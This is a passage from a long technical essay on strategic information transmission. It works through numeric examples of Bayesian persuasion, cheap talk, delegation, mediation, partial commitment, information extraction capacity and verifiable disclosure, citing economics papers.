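Only signals with five or six "yes" guesses could break this limit. If there are five and the second fact is among them, w is at least one half and the limit is at least 5. If the second fact is the one left out, she says "yes" to the third through sixth facts. The third is true only in 001000 and 111000, so those two strings must carry at least half the weight. The last three facts are false in both strings, so each must reach one half from the remaining weight. Only 010111 contains all three, so it must carry the other half. The second fact is true in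 that string, so w is again at least one half. With six "yes" guesses, the same argument applies, but the first fact must also reach one half. Of the strings still possible, it is true only in 111000, so that string carries the first half of the weight, which makes w equal to 1 and the limit 6. Since w averages to its prior value of one half, the sender cannot average more than 5.

The links hurt the sender because evidence for the third claim is also evidence against the last three. If the facts were independent, the sender could raise the third claim to even odds without changing the probabilities of the others.

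This sender still does not have to reveal anything. If it stays silent, five of the facts are at even odds, she says "yes" to all five, and the sender gets 5 again while she gets 3.1. As with the four claims in the previous section, her gain depends on how the sender breaks a tie. If the sender valued a "yes" to the third claim at 1.01 and the others at 1, it would strictly prefer the pooling scheme to silence. Every best scheme would then endorse the third claim 80% of the time, the most that obedience allows, and reveal that it is false the other 20%. When it is revealed to be false, four strings remain possible, and no mixture of them keeps all five remaining facts at even odds, so she would be sure to gain something. If the sender valued a "yes" to the third claim at 0.99 instead, silence would again be a best scheme.

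The smallest constant that bounds R_max/R_0 for every prior is therefore between 39/31 and 3/2. The six-fact example rules out 5/4, but by less than 0.01.

### A stricter standard of proof

With a single fact there are no links to help her, but she can refuse to be persuaded so cheaply. Return to the claim with probability 0.3, and suppose she promises to guess "yes" only if her posterior is at least t, where t is one half or more. The sender endorses every true case and as many false ones as the standard permits, so "yes" appears with probability p/t. She is right in all the true cases, which have probability p, and in all the "no" cases, which have probability 1 − p/t. Her accuracy is therefore

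1 + p − p/t.

| Standard t | How often she guesses "yes" | How often she is right | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 80% | 1/3 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 90% | 2/3 |
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 1 |

A receiver who demands certainty gets the whole truth, because the sender would rather have 30% than nothing.

She will want to break the promise. Say she has announced a standard of 0.75 and the sender offers signals that raise the probability of "yes" only to 0.6. If she keeps her word, she guesses "no" every time and is right 70% of the time, whereas giving in would make her right 80% of the time. But a sender that expects her to give in will lower the probability to 0.5, where she is again right only 70% of the time. The promise helps only if the sender believes that she would turn down evidence she would rather act on. If the sender does believe this, it will meet her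 standard, and she will never have to turn such evidence down.

In a long relationship, she may have good reason to reject such evidence. *Information Bargaining* (2025) considers a receiver who announces in advance what would satisfy her. By temporarily refusing to cooperate, she shows the sender that she is unhappy with the current scheme and pushes it to reveal more later. In one example, the receiver ignores the sender unless the scheme gives her a payoff at least as high as the sender's. Here, the sender's favourite scheme already gives her 0.7 and the sender 0.6, so that demand would achieve nothing and she would have to ask for more.

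She can also raise her standard of proof by making a promise that would hurt her to break. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) applies the same numbers to a regulator whom lobbyists want to keep a tax break. If she publicly promises to abolish it, she will lose some credibility, κ, by keeping it (saying "yes"). She now says "yes" only if her posterior minus κ is at least the probability that "no" is right, which means a posterior of (1 + κ)/2 or more. A loss of 0.5 therefore produces a standard of 0.75 and an accuracy of 90%. However, she says "yes" 40% of the time and loses 0.5 each time, so her net payoff is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The sender always leaves her indifferent after "yes", so any fixed loss exactly cancels the benefit of the better information.

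Tsakas and colleagues find two ways around this. If keeping her promise also brings her a small reward β, she is better off however large κ is, provided perfect evidence could still persuade her. In the example she ends up with 0.7 + β, the same as if she guessed "no" every time and collected the reward, though her decisions are now much more accurate.

The second way is to make the cost uncertain. Suppose the regulator asks for legal advice that will arrive after the lobbyists have designed their study but before she decides. There is an even chance that the advice makes a "yes" cost her 0.8, and otherwise it costs her nothing. The lobbyists can aim for a posterior of 0.5, which works only when there is no cost and gets them a "yes" 30% of the time. Or they can aim for 0.9, which works whether or not there is a cost and gets them a "yes" 33% of the time, so they choose 0.9. She is right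 about 97% of the time, and after an average cost of 0.13 she nets about 0.83. The possible cost makes the lobbyists meet the higher standard every time, but she incurs it on only half of her "yes" decisions.

### Limits on how often she says "yes"

Institutions often limit the number of favourable decisions instead of setting a standard for each one. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, start from a hiring committee that asks a professor to compare two of his graduates. He calls both great and will not choose between them until the committee says it can interview only one. He then concedes that one is a bit stronger. He wanted both to be interviewed, but if only one can be, he prefers the better candidate.

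Their alignment condition generalises his attitude. The sender prefers any given guess to be right, so it would rather see a "yes" on a true claim than on a false one, and a "no" on a false claim than on a true one. It may still prefer every "yes" to every "no". Su and colleagues also require the limit to be loose enough that a receiver who knew the state could always match it. Under these conditions, with two states and two actions, they prove that tightening the limit never leaves her worse off. A sender that wants "yes" endorses true cases first, so a lower limit removes only false ones. If she may say "yes" to at most 40% of cases in the one-fact example, the sender endorses all the true cases and one in seven of the false ones, and she is right 90% of the time, as with a standard of 0.75.

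The theorem, though, compares the best outcomes for her among the sender-optimal schemes. A sender that cares only about the number of "yes" guesses just barely meets the alignment condition, and it is indifferent to which cases make up the 40%. Half of those cases could be true and half false, and she would then be right only 70% of the time. Under a standard of 0.75, the sender has no such freedom, because it can reach 40% only by including every true case.

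A limit can even push her below R_0. Suppose the claim is true with probability 0.6 and she may say "yes" at most 60% of the time. Without the limit she would always say "yes" and be right 60% of the time. If the sender now stays silent, she has to turn down 40% of cases blindly, and her accuracy drops to 52%. The usual floor does not protect her, because the limit has taken away her default action. A sender with the slightest preference for true cases would reveal everything and bring her to 100%, while one with the slightest preference for false cases would stay silent. (Su and colleagues offer their own example of harm from an unaligned sender, but it does not quite work. The sender in it stops at even odds, although the receiver would accept slightly less. A sender that went to her actual limit would leave her equally well off with and without the constraint.)

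With three states, alignment is no longer enough. In another example from Su and colleagues, three equally likely states can be read as strong, middling and weak candidates, with hire, trial and reject as the matching decisions. The sender gains most from hiring a strong or middling candidate. With no limit on hiring, it recommends hiring both kinds and rejecting the weak, and the receiver's expected payoff is 3. If she may hire at most half of all candidates, half of the middling ones can no longer be hired. The sender then recommends a trial for them and for an equal number of weak candidates, whom she would otherwise have rejected. Her payoff falls to 17/6, or about 2.83. Su and colleagues state that extra conditions on both parties' preferences restore the result for three states, but they omit the proof and consider the conditions restrictive. They also note that a committee might invent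 a limit to get honest advice, but do not analyse what happens once senders suspect this.

### When she does not know what the sender can show

A receiver who knows exactly what evidence the sender can produce can demand it. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023) let her commit to a rule that depends on both the sender's scheme and the signal. She responds normally if the sender uses its most informative scheme, and otherwise takes the action the sender likes least, whatever the evidence. In the one-fact example, she threatens to guess "no" every time unless the sender reveals everything, and the sender does so to keep its 30%.

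The threat backfires if she overestimates how accurate a test the sender can run. If the best available test is wrong one time in five, a positive result raises her probability of "yes" only to 0.63. If she demands full disclosure, or sets any standard above 0.63, she then guesses "no" every time and is right 70% of the time, when she could have been right 80% of the time by following the test.

She also cannot rely on the sender to tell her how good its tests are. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) studies the one-fact game when only the sender knows its best test. At a prior of 0.3, a test that is right 70% of the time is just good enough to persuade her and comes back positive in 42% of cases, while a perfect test comes back positive in only 30%. If she acted on the best test the sender admitted to having, a sender with the perfect test would pretend to have the weaker one to persuade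 her more often.

The decision-maker's best rule is a quota with a minimum standard. She promises the same overall share of "yes" guesses to any sender that can back them with evidence at even odds or better, and she fills the quota starting with the strongest evidence. With a quota of 36%, a sender with a perfect test fills it by mixing a few false cases in with the true ones, and she is right 94% of the time. If the sender's best test is right 80% of the time, she accepts nearly all the positive results and is right about 79% of the time. A better test doesn't change the sender's share of "yes" guesses, so the sender has no reason to hide it. This assumes that an indifferent sender chooses whatever is best for her.

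Bergemann and colleagues go further and suppose that she knows neither the sender's evidence nor its tastes, only that its payoff is her own plus a bonus that depends on her action alone. The bonus can be of any size and can favour any action. If she commits to a quota, fixing in advance exactly how often she will take each action, the sender can no longer affect its expected bonus. It can then raise its expected payoff only by raising hers, so it gives her the most useful evidence it has. They measure a rule by its worst-case *regret*, where regret is the gap between her payoff and what she would have got from the sender's best evidence if she had been free to use it as she liked. They prove that some quota has worst-case regret at least as low as that of any other rule.

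In the one-fact example, the best quota is about 22.5% "yes" guesses, which never leaves her more than about 9 points short. Without a quota, she could fall as much as 30 points short. The drawback is that she must fill the quota even when the sender has nothing to show her, and then she is right 61% of the time instead of 70%.

This depends on the sender caring at least a little about her being right. A sender that cares only about getting a "yes" would be indifferent once she had fixed the quota, and might tell her nothing. Bergemann and colleagues also consider a receiver who cannot rule out any sender preferences, including wanting her to be wrong. Her best rule is still a quota, but she now sets it as if the sender had only the least evidence it is certain to have. If the sender is not certain to have any evidence, she guesses "no" every time and gets R_0.

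## A sender who is free to misreport

Every sender so far has had to stick to a scheme that the receiver knew. Many advisers instead look at the facts and then say whatever suits them. Economists call this *cheap talk* when sending a message has no direct downside for the sender and the receiver cannot check it.

In the one-fact example, a sender that always wants "yes" and is free to misreport can't give her any information. If one message made her more likely to guess "yes" than another, the sender would send it whatever the truth was, so it would carry no information. She is still right 70% of the time, as she was with a committed sender, but she now never guesses "yes", compared with 60% of the time before.

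A sender can still communicate something if the action it wants the decision-maker to take depends on the state. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the model that economists still use to work out how much the sender can communicate.

### Why the sender can only communicate intervals

Suppose a manager has to set the budget y for a project, and a specialist knows the right budget, θ. To the manager, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Her loss is (y − θ)², the square of her error. The specialist wants the budget to be θ + b, where b is a constant bias that both of them know, so its loss is (y − θ − b)². The specialist sends the manager any message it likes, and she then sets the budget.

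The specialist cannot reveal θ exactly. If each state produced its own message, the decision-maker would work out θ and set y = θ. The specialist would then do better by sending the message for state θ + b.

The messages that survive are those sent in an *equilibrium*, in which neither party can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Of any two budgets that she sometimes sets in equilibrium, the specialist prefers the larger whenever the specialist's ideal, θ + b, lies above their midpoint. The specialist therefore prefers the smaller budget in every state below a cut-off and the larger one in every state above it. Because this is true of every pair, the states that lead to any given budget form an interval. The specialist's message tells her only which interval θ is in, however elaborate its language.

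The budgets also can't be too close together. Let y_1 and y_2 be neighbouring budgets and t the cut-off between them, so that t + b = (y_1 + y_2)/2. She sets y_1 equal to the average of states below t, so y_1 is at most t. Substituting this gives y_2 − y_1 ≥ 2b, so only a limited number of budgets fit between 0 and 1.

Crawford and Sobel prove that equilibria of this kind exist for a wide range of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, identify incorrect statements in the existence proof, give a counterexample to one, and supply a correct proof of the same theorem. With equally likely states and squared losses, the intervals can be calculated directly.

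### How much she loses

She sets each budget at the midpoint of its interval. At a cut-off, the specialist's ideal must lie halfway between the two neighbouring midpoints, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The specialist is therefore more precise about low states than about high ones. Because it always wants a larger budget, she has more reason to believe it when it asks for a small one.

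With N intervals, the lengths add up to 1 only if the lowest has length

1/N − 2b(N − 1).

This must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if N(N − 1) < 1/(2b).

On an interval of length L, her average squared error is L²/12, and the state falls there with probability L. Her expected loss is therefore the sum of the L³, divided by 12. Write each length as 1/N + d, where the d are evenly spaced around zero in steps of 4b. The d and their cubes each sum to zero, and their squares sum to 4b²N(N² − 1)/3. Expanding the cubes then gives

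loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

An aligned sender limited to N messages would use N equal intervals and leave her with a loss of 1/(12N²). The rest of her loss with a biased sender arises because the bias makes the intervals unequal.

Take b = 0.1. Two intervals are possible because 2 × 1 is less than 5, but three are not, because 3 × 2 is more than 5. The lower interval has length 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the specialist reports only whether θ is below or above 0.3, and the decision-maker sets a budget of 0.15 or 0.65. At θ = 0.3 the specialist's ideal budget is 0.4, halfway between the two. The decision-maker's loss is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.0308. Without the specialist, she would set a budget of 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.0833. Full information would cut her loss to zero, so the specialist's report gives her 63% of the benefit of full information.

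Two intervals are possible only when b is below 0.25. When b is 0.25 or more, the specialist can tell the decision-maker nothing, even though its ideal budget still rises one for one with hers.

With a bias of only 0.01, seven intervals are possible, the loss is about 0.0033, and the share recovered is 96%. If the budget were always too large by 0.01, she would lose only 0.0001. She loses about 33 times as much because she cannot trust the specialist's exact figure.

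These numbers describe the most informative equilibrium, but there are always others. In one, the specialist sends uninformative messages and she ignores them, and neither has a reason to change. She is therefore guaranteed only R_0, which she keeps in every equilibrium because she knows how the messages depend on the state. There is some reason to hope for the most informative equilibrium, because Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions which this example satisfies, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender has seen the state.

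### Commitment and delegation

With a constant bias, a committed sender would reveal everything. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, note this in passing, and the proof is short. Under any known scheme, she sets y equal to the average of θ given the signal, so her error y − θ averages zero. Expanding the sender's expected loss gives

average of (y − θ − b)² = average of (y − θ)² + b².

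The sender's loss is always the decision-maker's loss plus b². No scheme can change b², so the sender does best with full disclosure, which brings the decision-maker's loss to zero. At b = 0.1, the sender would then lose 0.01, compared with about 0.0408 when it is free to misreport. The decision-maker also loses more when the sender has that freedom.

If the specialist cannot commit, the decision-maker might instead let it set the budget. It always chooses θ + b, so she loses b², or 0.01 at b = 0.1. This is less than she loses by listening to its reports whenever they convey any information, because with two or more intervals the term b²(N² − 1)/3 in the cheap-talk loss is already at least b². When b is above 0.25, talk conveys nothing and she loses 1/12, so letting the specialist decide is still better if b² is below 1/12, or b below about 0.29.

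Delegation has no floor, however. At b = 0.5 she would lose 0.25, three times what she loses with no adviser.

She can improve on this by letting the specialist choose any budget up to a cap c. It gets its ideal in states up to c − b and takes the cap above that, so her loss is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

Per unit of increase, raising c adds b² to her loss in the states where the specialist gets its way and reduces her loss in the others by (1 − c)². These rates are equal at c = 1 − b, which gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3. At b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and she loses about 0.0087. The rule makes sense for biases up to one half, where it is no better than deciding alone. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no binding rule does better for her, even one that sometimes chooses the budget at random. They cite Dessein's *Authority and communication in organizations* (2002) among the earlier work on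 delegation.

Delegation works only if she cannot reverse the specialist's decision. Once the specialist has chosen 0.6, she knows that θ is 0.5 and would rather set the budget at 0.5. If the specialist expects her to do that, it will ask for more, and the interaction becomes cheap talk again.

### A neutral mediator

Sometimes she cannot give up the final decision. Goltsman and colleagues ask how far a trusted mediator could help by hearing the specialist's report in private and then recommending a budget, which she remains free to reject. They find that her loss is at least

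b(1 − b)/3,

which is 0.03 at b = 0.1, and that a mediator can achieve this for any bias below one half.

To derive the bound, let L be the decision-maker's expected loss and k the specialist's loss when the state is 0. The mediator's rule must make truthful reporting best for the specialist and following the recommendation best for the decision-maker. Because the specialist is already sending its best report, a change in the state affects its payoff only directly. As θ rises, that payoff therefore changes at the rate 2(y(θ) − θ − b), where y(θ) is the average recommendation in state θ.

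Adding up these changes from state 0 and averaging over all states, the specialist's expected payoff is −k plus the integral of 2(1 − θ)(y(θ) − θ − b). Each recommendation equals the average of the states behind it. The recommendations therefore average one half, and the average of θ times the recommendation is 1/3 − L. With these two facts the integral comes to 2L − b. But the specialist's expected payoff is also −(L + b²), as before. Setting the two expressions equal gives

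L = [b(1 − b) + k]/3.

Since k cannot be negative, L is at least b(1 − b)/3. The equation also applies to cheap talk, where it explains the whole gap between 0.0308 and 0.03. In state 0, the specialist gets a budget of 0.15 but would prefer 0.1, so k is 0.0025, and a third of that is about 0.0008.

To reach 0.03, the mediator has to make k zero by recommending exactly b in the lowest state. It can do this by adding a little noise. Goltsman and colleagues describe such a rule, taken from work by Blume, Board and Kawamura. At b = 0.1, the mediator sorts reports into three intervals, with cut-offs at 0.04 and 0.32, and normally recommends 0.1, 0.18 or 0.66 respectively. With probability 1/126, it ignores the report and recommends 0.1.

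Without the noise, she would respond to the lowest recommendation with a budget of 0.02, the average of the states between 0 and 0.04. A specialist who saw 0.04 would want 0.14 and would claim a higher state to get 0.18. With the noise, the lowest recommendation occasionally comes from a high state, which raises her best response to 0.1. Since 0.1 and 0.18 are equally far from 0.14, the specialist is willing to tell the truth, and the third interval becomes possible. A small amount of noise therefore makes a misaligned sender more useful here, although noise made an aligned sender less useful in the one-fact example.

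For biases up to 1/8, the two parties can do equally well without a mediator by talking for a second round. Krishna and Morgan designed the conversation, and Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can improve on it. At b = 0.1, the specialist first says whether θ is above or below 0.2. If it says "below", she sets a budget of 0.1. If it says "above", they draw a lottery. With probability 4/9 the conversation ends and she sets 0.6. Otherwise the specialist also says whether θ is above 0.4, and she sets 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if not. The risk of getting 0.6 discourages the specialist from exaggerating. At θ = 0.2, it would like 0.3, so saying "below" gives it a loss of 0.04, and saying "above" gives it an average loss of 4/9 × 0.09 = 0.04.

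Neither side should be able to influence the lottery. The two sides could each name a number from 0 to 8 at the same time, add the numbers, and end the conversation if the remainder after dividing by 9 is below 4. If either side picks at random, every remainder is equally likely.

For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed limit on rounds can do as well as the mediator. Above 1/2, the decision-maker gains nothing from talk, a mediator or a binding rule, though a committed sender would still reveal everything.

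| Arrangement | Her loss at b = 0.1 | Share recovered at b = 0.1 | Share recovered at b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.0833 | 0 | 0 |
| One message, sender free to misreport | 0.0308 | 63% | 0 |
| Neutral mediator | 0.0300 | 64% | 25% |
| Sender decides | 0.0100 | 88% | 25% |
| Sender decides under a cap | 0.0087 | 90% | 50% |
| Sender commits to a scheme | 0 | 100% | 100% |

At b = 0.1, it matters a great deal to the decision-maker whether she listens to the sender or delegates the decision, but hardly at all whether they communicate directly or through a mediator.

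### A sender who is bound only some of the time

Real commitments are often partial. For example, a company may have a disclosure policy that managers sometimes override. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a sender who announces a scheme but keeps to it only with probability x. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and sends any message they like. The receiver cannot tell whether the message followed the scheme. The model reduces to ordinary persuasion at x = 1 and to cheap talk at x = 0.

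In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is good or bad with equal probability. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 or −1/4. The firm makes a large investment if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4 and doesn't invest if it is at most 1/4. With no report, the firm makes a small investment and expects to earn 1/4, compared with 1/2 if it had full information.

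If the bank is fully independent, the leader's best report produces posteriors of 3/4 and 1/4 equally often. The firm makes a large investment after the favourable report and a small one after the unfavourable report. In both cases, it is indifferent between that choice and the next smaller one. Its expected payoff is still 1/4, so the share recovered is 0.

Suppose the leader can dictate the message one time in three. The old report would no longer persuade the firm to make a large investment, because the firm would know that some favourable messages came from the leader. The leader now does best by commissioning a report that reveals the state completely. A favourable message then appears in every good economy and in the third of bad economies where the leader interferes, so the posterior probability of a good economy after a favourable message is exactly 3/4. The firm now expects 1/3,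 and the share recovered is one third.

The leader's interference adds false good news to the message, so the message stays persuasive only if the official report stops adding any of its own. An unfavourable message then proves that the economy is bad, and the firm no longer makes small investments in bad economies.

This benefit exists only when x is between 2/3 and 3/4, where the firm's expected payoff is 1 − x and so rises steadily as the bank becomes less credible. If x is 3/4 or more, the leader can adjust the official report to offset the interference exactly, and the firm's payoff stays at 1/4. Below 2/3, even a fully revealing report cannot bring the posterior up to 3/4, so the leader does best by communicating nothing. The firm's payoff drops straight back to 1/4, and average investment, counting large as 2 and small as 1, falls from 4/3 to 1. A receiver would find it hard to aim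 for so narrow a range, particularly since the calculation assumes that the parties settle on the leader's favourite equilibrium.

Lipnowski and colleagues find that a receiver can gain from lower credibility when a fully credible sender would have revealed intermediate information, as the bank did with posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4. The one-fact receiver cannot gain this way. The sender's best scheme already gives her a conclusive "no", so she is right 70% of the time whatever the sender's credibility.

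A constant bias can reverse the effect. Lipnowski and colleagues report a result by Min (2021) that, in Crawford and Sobel's budget-style model, both parties are strictly better off when there is some chance of commitment than when there is none. A committed specialist wants the decision-maker to know θ, whereas the head of state only wants investment. Whether the decision-maker should want a more tightly bound adviser therefore depends on what that adviser would choose to reveal.

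### Recovering long messages exactly

The receiver can also be the one who commits, by announcing in advance how she will interpret whatever the sender sends. Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, ask how many different messages she can then recover without error from a sender who may lie.

They give the example of the boy who cried wolf, who enjoys a false alarm but also wants the villagers to come when there is a wolf. If the villagers will believe him on a single night, he raises the alarm whether or not there is a wolf. Suppose they instead promise to turn out on exactly ten of the next thirty nights, and a wolf comes on ten of those nights. Every false alarm then uses up a response he needs for a real wolf, so he tells the truth if he loses more from an unanswered wolf than he gains from a false alarm. The promise works like the quotas in the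 previous section.

In the general model, the sender sees a sequence of n symbols. Its payoff in each position depends on the true symbol and the symbol the receiver concludes, and is 0 when the two match. Its overall payoff is the average over positions. Vora and Kulkarni draw a *sender graph*, with a point for each possible sequence and a line between two sequences if the sender would gain or break even by passing one of them off as the other. An *independent set* is a collection of sequences with no lines between them.

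The most sequences she can be sure of recovering is the size of the largest independent set. She does this by choosing such a set and ruling out every conclusion outside it. If the true sequence is in the set, any other available conclusion would leave the sender strictly worse off, so it tells the truth. She cannot be sure of recovering more, because a larger set would include two linked sequences, and the sender could pass one off as the other without making itself worse off. Vora and Kulkarni assume that an indifferent sender does whatever is worst for her, unlike the persuasion models that resolve ties in the sender's favour.

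Two senders with three symbols show how this works. The table gives each sender's payoff when the decision-maker concludes 0, 1 or 2. Both sets of payoffs come from Vora and Kulkarni.

| True symbol | First sender's payoffs for 0, 1, 2 | Second sender's payoffs for 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1.5 |
| 1 | −1, 0, 0 | −2.5, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −2, −1, 0 | −2.5, −1, 0 |

For a single symbol, the two graphs are identical. Each sender gains by passing off 0 as 1 and breaks even by passing off 1 as 2, so the graph is a path from 0 to 1 to 2. If the decision-maker believes every report, she can be sure of recovering only 2. If she announces that she will treat a report of 1 as a 2, the sender can no longer gain by disguising a 0, so she recovers both 0 and 2 but never 1. "Recovering" a symbol means being right whenever it occurs, even if she cannot tell that she is right. When she concludes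 2, for example, the truth could be 1 or 2.

The two senders differ when sequences are longer. Suppose the decision-maker accepts only sequences in which 0, 1 and 2 occur equally often, and the true sequence is one of these. If the sender reports some 0 as a 1, it must report another symbol as 0 to keep the counts equal. Its lies therefore form loops, such as 0 reported as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0. This loop gives the second sender a total of 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the other four possible loops also have negative totals, so it tells the truth. The first sender can report a 0 as a 1 and a 1 as a 0 for a total of 1 − 1 = 0, so she cannot rely on it to tell the truth.

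Vora and Kulkarni define the *information extraction capacity* as the limit, as n grows, of the nth root of the number of sequences she can recover. It is 2 for the first sender and 3 for the second, the highest possible value with three symbols. Their general upper bound comes from averaging the payoffs for lying in the two directions between each pair of symbols. For the first sender, this gives a graph in which only 0 and 1 are linked, and the capacity of that graph is 2. For sequences of 30 symbols, she can recover about 1.07 billion from the first sender and at least 5.5 trillion from the second. The difference depends entirely on the size of the gains and losses from lying, because their signs are the same for both senders.

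Claude Shannon had defined a similar capacity for noisy channels. In his graph, a line joins two inputs that the channel can turn into the same output, and an independent set is a list of inputs that the recipient can always tell apart. If a sender neither gains nor loses from lies between linked symbols and loses 1 from any other lie, its information extraction capacity equals Shannon's capacity for the same graph. For five symbols linked in a pentagon, the decision-maker can recover only two single symbols, but five pairs, namely 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. The capacity is √5, about 2.24, rather than 2. Shannon capacity is hard to compute in general, so the capacity of a strategic sender is too.

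If the messages also pass through a noisy channel, the number of sequences she can recover grows at the sender's rate or the channel's rate, whichever is smaller. A better channel therefore doesn't help once the sender's incentives are the tighter limit.

Even with a capacity of 3, the receiver may recover only a small share of sequences. There are about 206 trillion sequences of 30 symbols, and the balanced ones that she recovers from the second sender make up only 2.7% of them. If all sequences are equally likely, her rule guarantees a correct answer only that often. Vora and Kulkarni (2023), in *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, therefore study a receiver who knows how likely each symbol is and wants her probability of error to approach zero as the sequence gets longer. She again does best by decoding only some sequences correctly, mainly those whose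 symbols occur in roughly the expected proportions. If she also tries to recover very unusual sequences, she gives the sender more ways to lie about the ordinary ones. For two symbols and exact recovery, they find a condition on the sender's payoffs under which some rule brings her probability of error down to zero. If the condition fails, that probability approaches one whatever rule she announces.

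## A sender who can hide evidence or options but cannot forge them

A receiver has to discount anything a sender could say whether or not it was true. Inspection reports, test results and signed contracts are harder to fake. A car dealer can hide a bad inspection report but cannot easily forge a good one. This limit on the sender can help the receiver more than the sender's commitment does, and in the best case she learns everything.

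### Why silence gives the sender away

Suppose a used car has a grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the seller holds a certificate that proves the grade. The buyer pays what she expects the car to be worth, and the seller wants as much as possible. If every seller stayed silent, she would pay 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their certificates. Silence would then mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, worth 2 on average, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. The remaining cars would be worth 1.5 on average, so sellers with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 gain nothing by showing the certificate, so the buyer learns every grade.

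Economists call this *unravelling*. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) trace it to a 1980 paper by Grossman and Oliver Hart and to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom. The salesperson in those papers can conceal what he knows about a product but cannot misreport it.

The same reasoning applies to the claim that is true with probability 0.3. If the sender always has proof, it shows the proof when the claim is true, so the receiver can infer from silence that the claim is false. She is right every time, compared with 70% of the time against a committed sender. The sender would prefer to commit in advance to a vaguer scheme, but once it holds proof of a true claim, it does better by showing it.

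Unravelling needs several things to hold at once.

- The buyer knows that the seller has the certificate.
- Showing it is free. If it cost the seller 0.6, a seller with a 2 would net 1.4 by showing the certificate and 1.5 by staying silent, and the process would stop there.
- The buyer knows which way the seller leans. If some sellers wanted a low valuation, silence could come from either end of the scale.
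- She draws the inference, which is a matter for experiments. A buyer who goes on paying 3 for silence overpays for every car graded 1 or 2.
- The seller gains from each improvement in her opinion.

The last condition often fails when the decision is yes or no. Suppose the one-fact example is divided into ten equally likely cases, and the claim is true in the first three. The sender can prove any true statement about which case holds, and it proves "this is one of the first six" whenever that is true. The receiver's posterior is then exactly one half, and she guesses "yes". In the three cases where the claim is true, the sender could prove more, but it gains nothing by doing so because she already guesses "yes". She therefore guesses "yes" 60% of the time and is right 70% of the time, just as with the committed sender, even though the sender says nothing false and she knows that it is fully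 informed.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reports Titova and Zhang's general condition for this. A sender who cares only about the receiver's action can get its full commitment payoff from verifiable disclosure if and only if some optimal scheme involves no randomness and the sender never gains by revealing the state instead. The ten cases also have an equilibrium that is much better for the receiver. If she reads every vague statement in the way least favourable to the sender, the sender has to prove the claim whenever it is true, and she is always right.

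### When the evidence may not exist

A sender may be silent because it has nothing to show. Hart and colleagues credit Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with the first models of this problem, which concern company accounts. In these models, investors cannot tell whether a manager has received information about the firm. Managers disclose only information that is better than some threshold, so those with bad news look the same to investors as those with no news.

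Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.6 and the sender wants the receiver to say "yes". With probability q, the sender has proof of whether the claim is true. Otherwise it has no proof and cannot prove that it has none. It shows its proof if the claim is true and hides it if the claim is false. The sender is therefore silent whenever the claim is false (probability 0.4) and when the claim is true but it has no proof (probability 0.6(1 − q)).

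The receiver guesses "yes" after silence only if 0.6(1 − q) is at least 0.4, which means that q is at most 1/3. In that range she guesses "yes" whatever happens and is right 60% of the time, as she would be without the sender. When q is above 1/3, she guesses "no" after silence. She is then right in all the false cases and in the true cases with proof, so her accuracy is

0.4 + 0.6q.

An honest adviser with the same access to evidence would show whatever it had. The decision-maker would then be right whenever there was proof and 60% of the time otherwise, so her accuracy would be 0.6 + 0.4q.

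| Chance that proof exists (q) | How often she guesses "yes" | How often she is right | With an honest adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| 1/3 | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 88% | 92% |
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

At q = 0.5 the sender's motives cost her ten points and the missing evidence costs her twenty. The share recovered is one quarter.

Better access to evidence can hurt the sender. As q rises past 1/3, the sender goes from getting "yes" every time to getting it only about 20% of the time, because the decision-maker no longer says "yes" when the sender stays silent.

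Hiding evidence does no damage if the receiver's default is already "no". With a prior of 0.3, she guesses "no" after silence whether or not she suspects the sender. The sender hides only proof that the claim is false, and she acts as if it were false anyway. Her accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3q, the same as with an honest adviser. Someone inclined to refuse can therefore use a biased adviser to search for reasons to accept without losing accuracy.

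The figures for q above 1/3 assume that the sender shows good proof when it has it. In another equilibrium, the sender never shows anything, so the receiver learns nothing from silence and always guesses "yes". A sender with good proof has no reason to show it, since it gets a "yes" either way. Hart and colleagues exclude such outcomes by considering only *truth-leaning* equilibria, in which a sender reveals everything whenever doing so is at least as good for it as anything else.

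This requirement can be too strong for a yes-or-no decision. According to *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020), a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist when the receiver has finitely many actions, and the example at q = 0.5 shows why. If she guesses "no" after silence, a sender with bad proof loses nothing by showing it, so it does. Silence then comes only from senders without proof, so her posterior returns to 0.6 and she should guess "yes". But if she guesses "yes", senders with bad proof hide it again.

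Suppose the sender gets a small reward for revealing everything, worth 1% as much as a "yes". Senders with bad proof then hide it half the time, which leaves the receiver with exactly even odds after silence, and she guesses "yes" after 1% of silences. Her accuracy is still 70%.

### When a promise about reading evidence adds nothing

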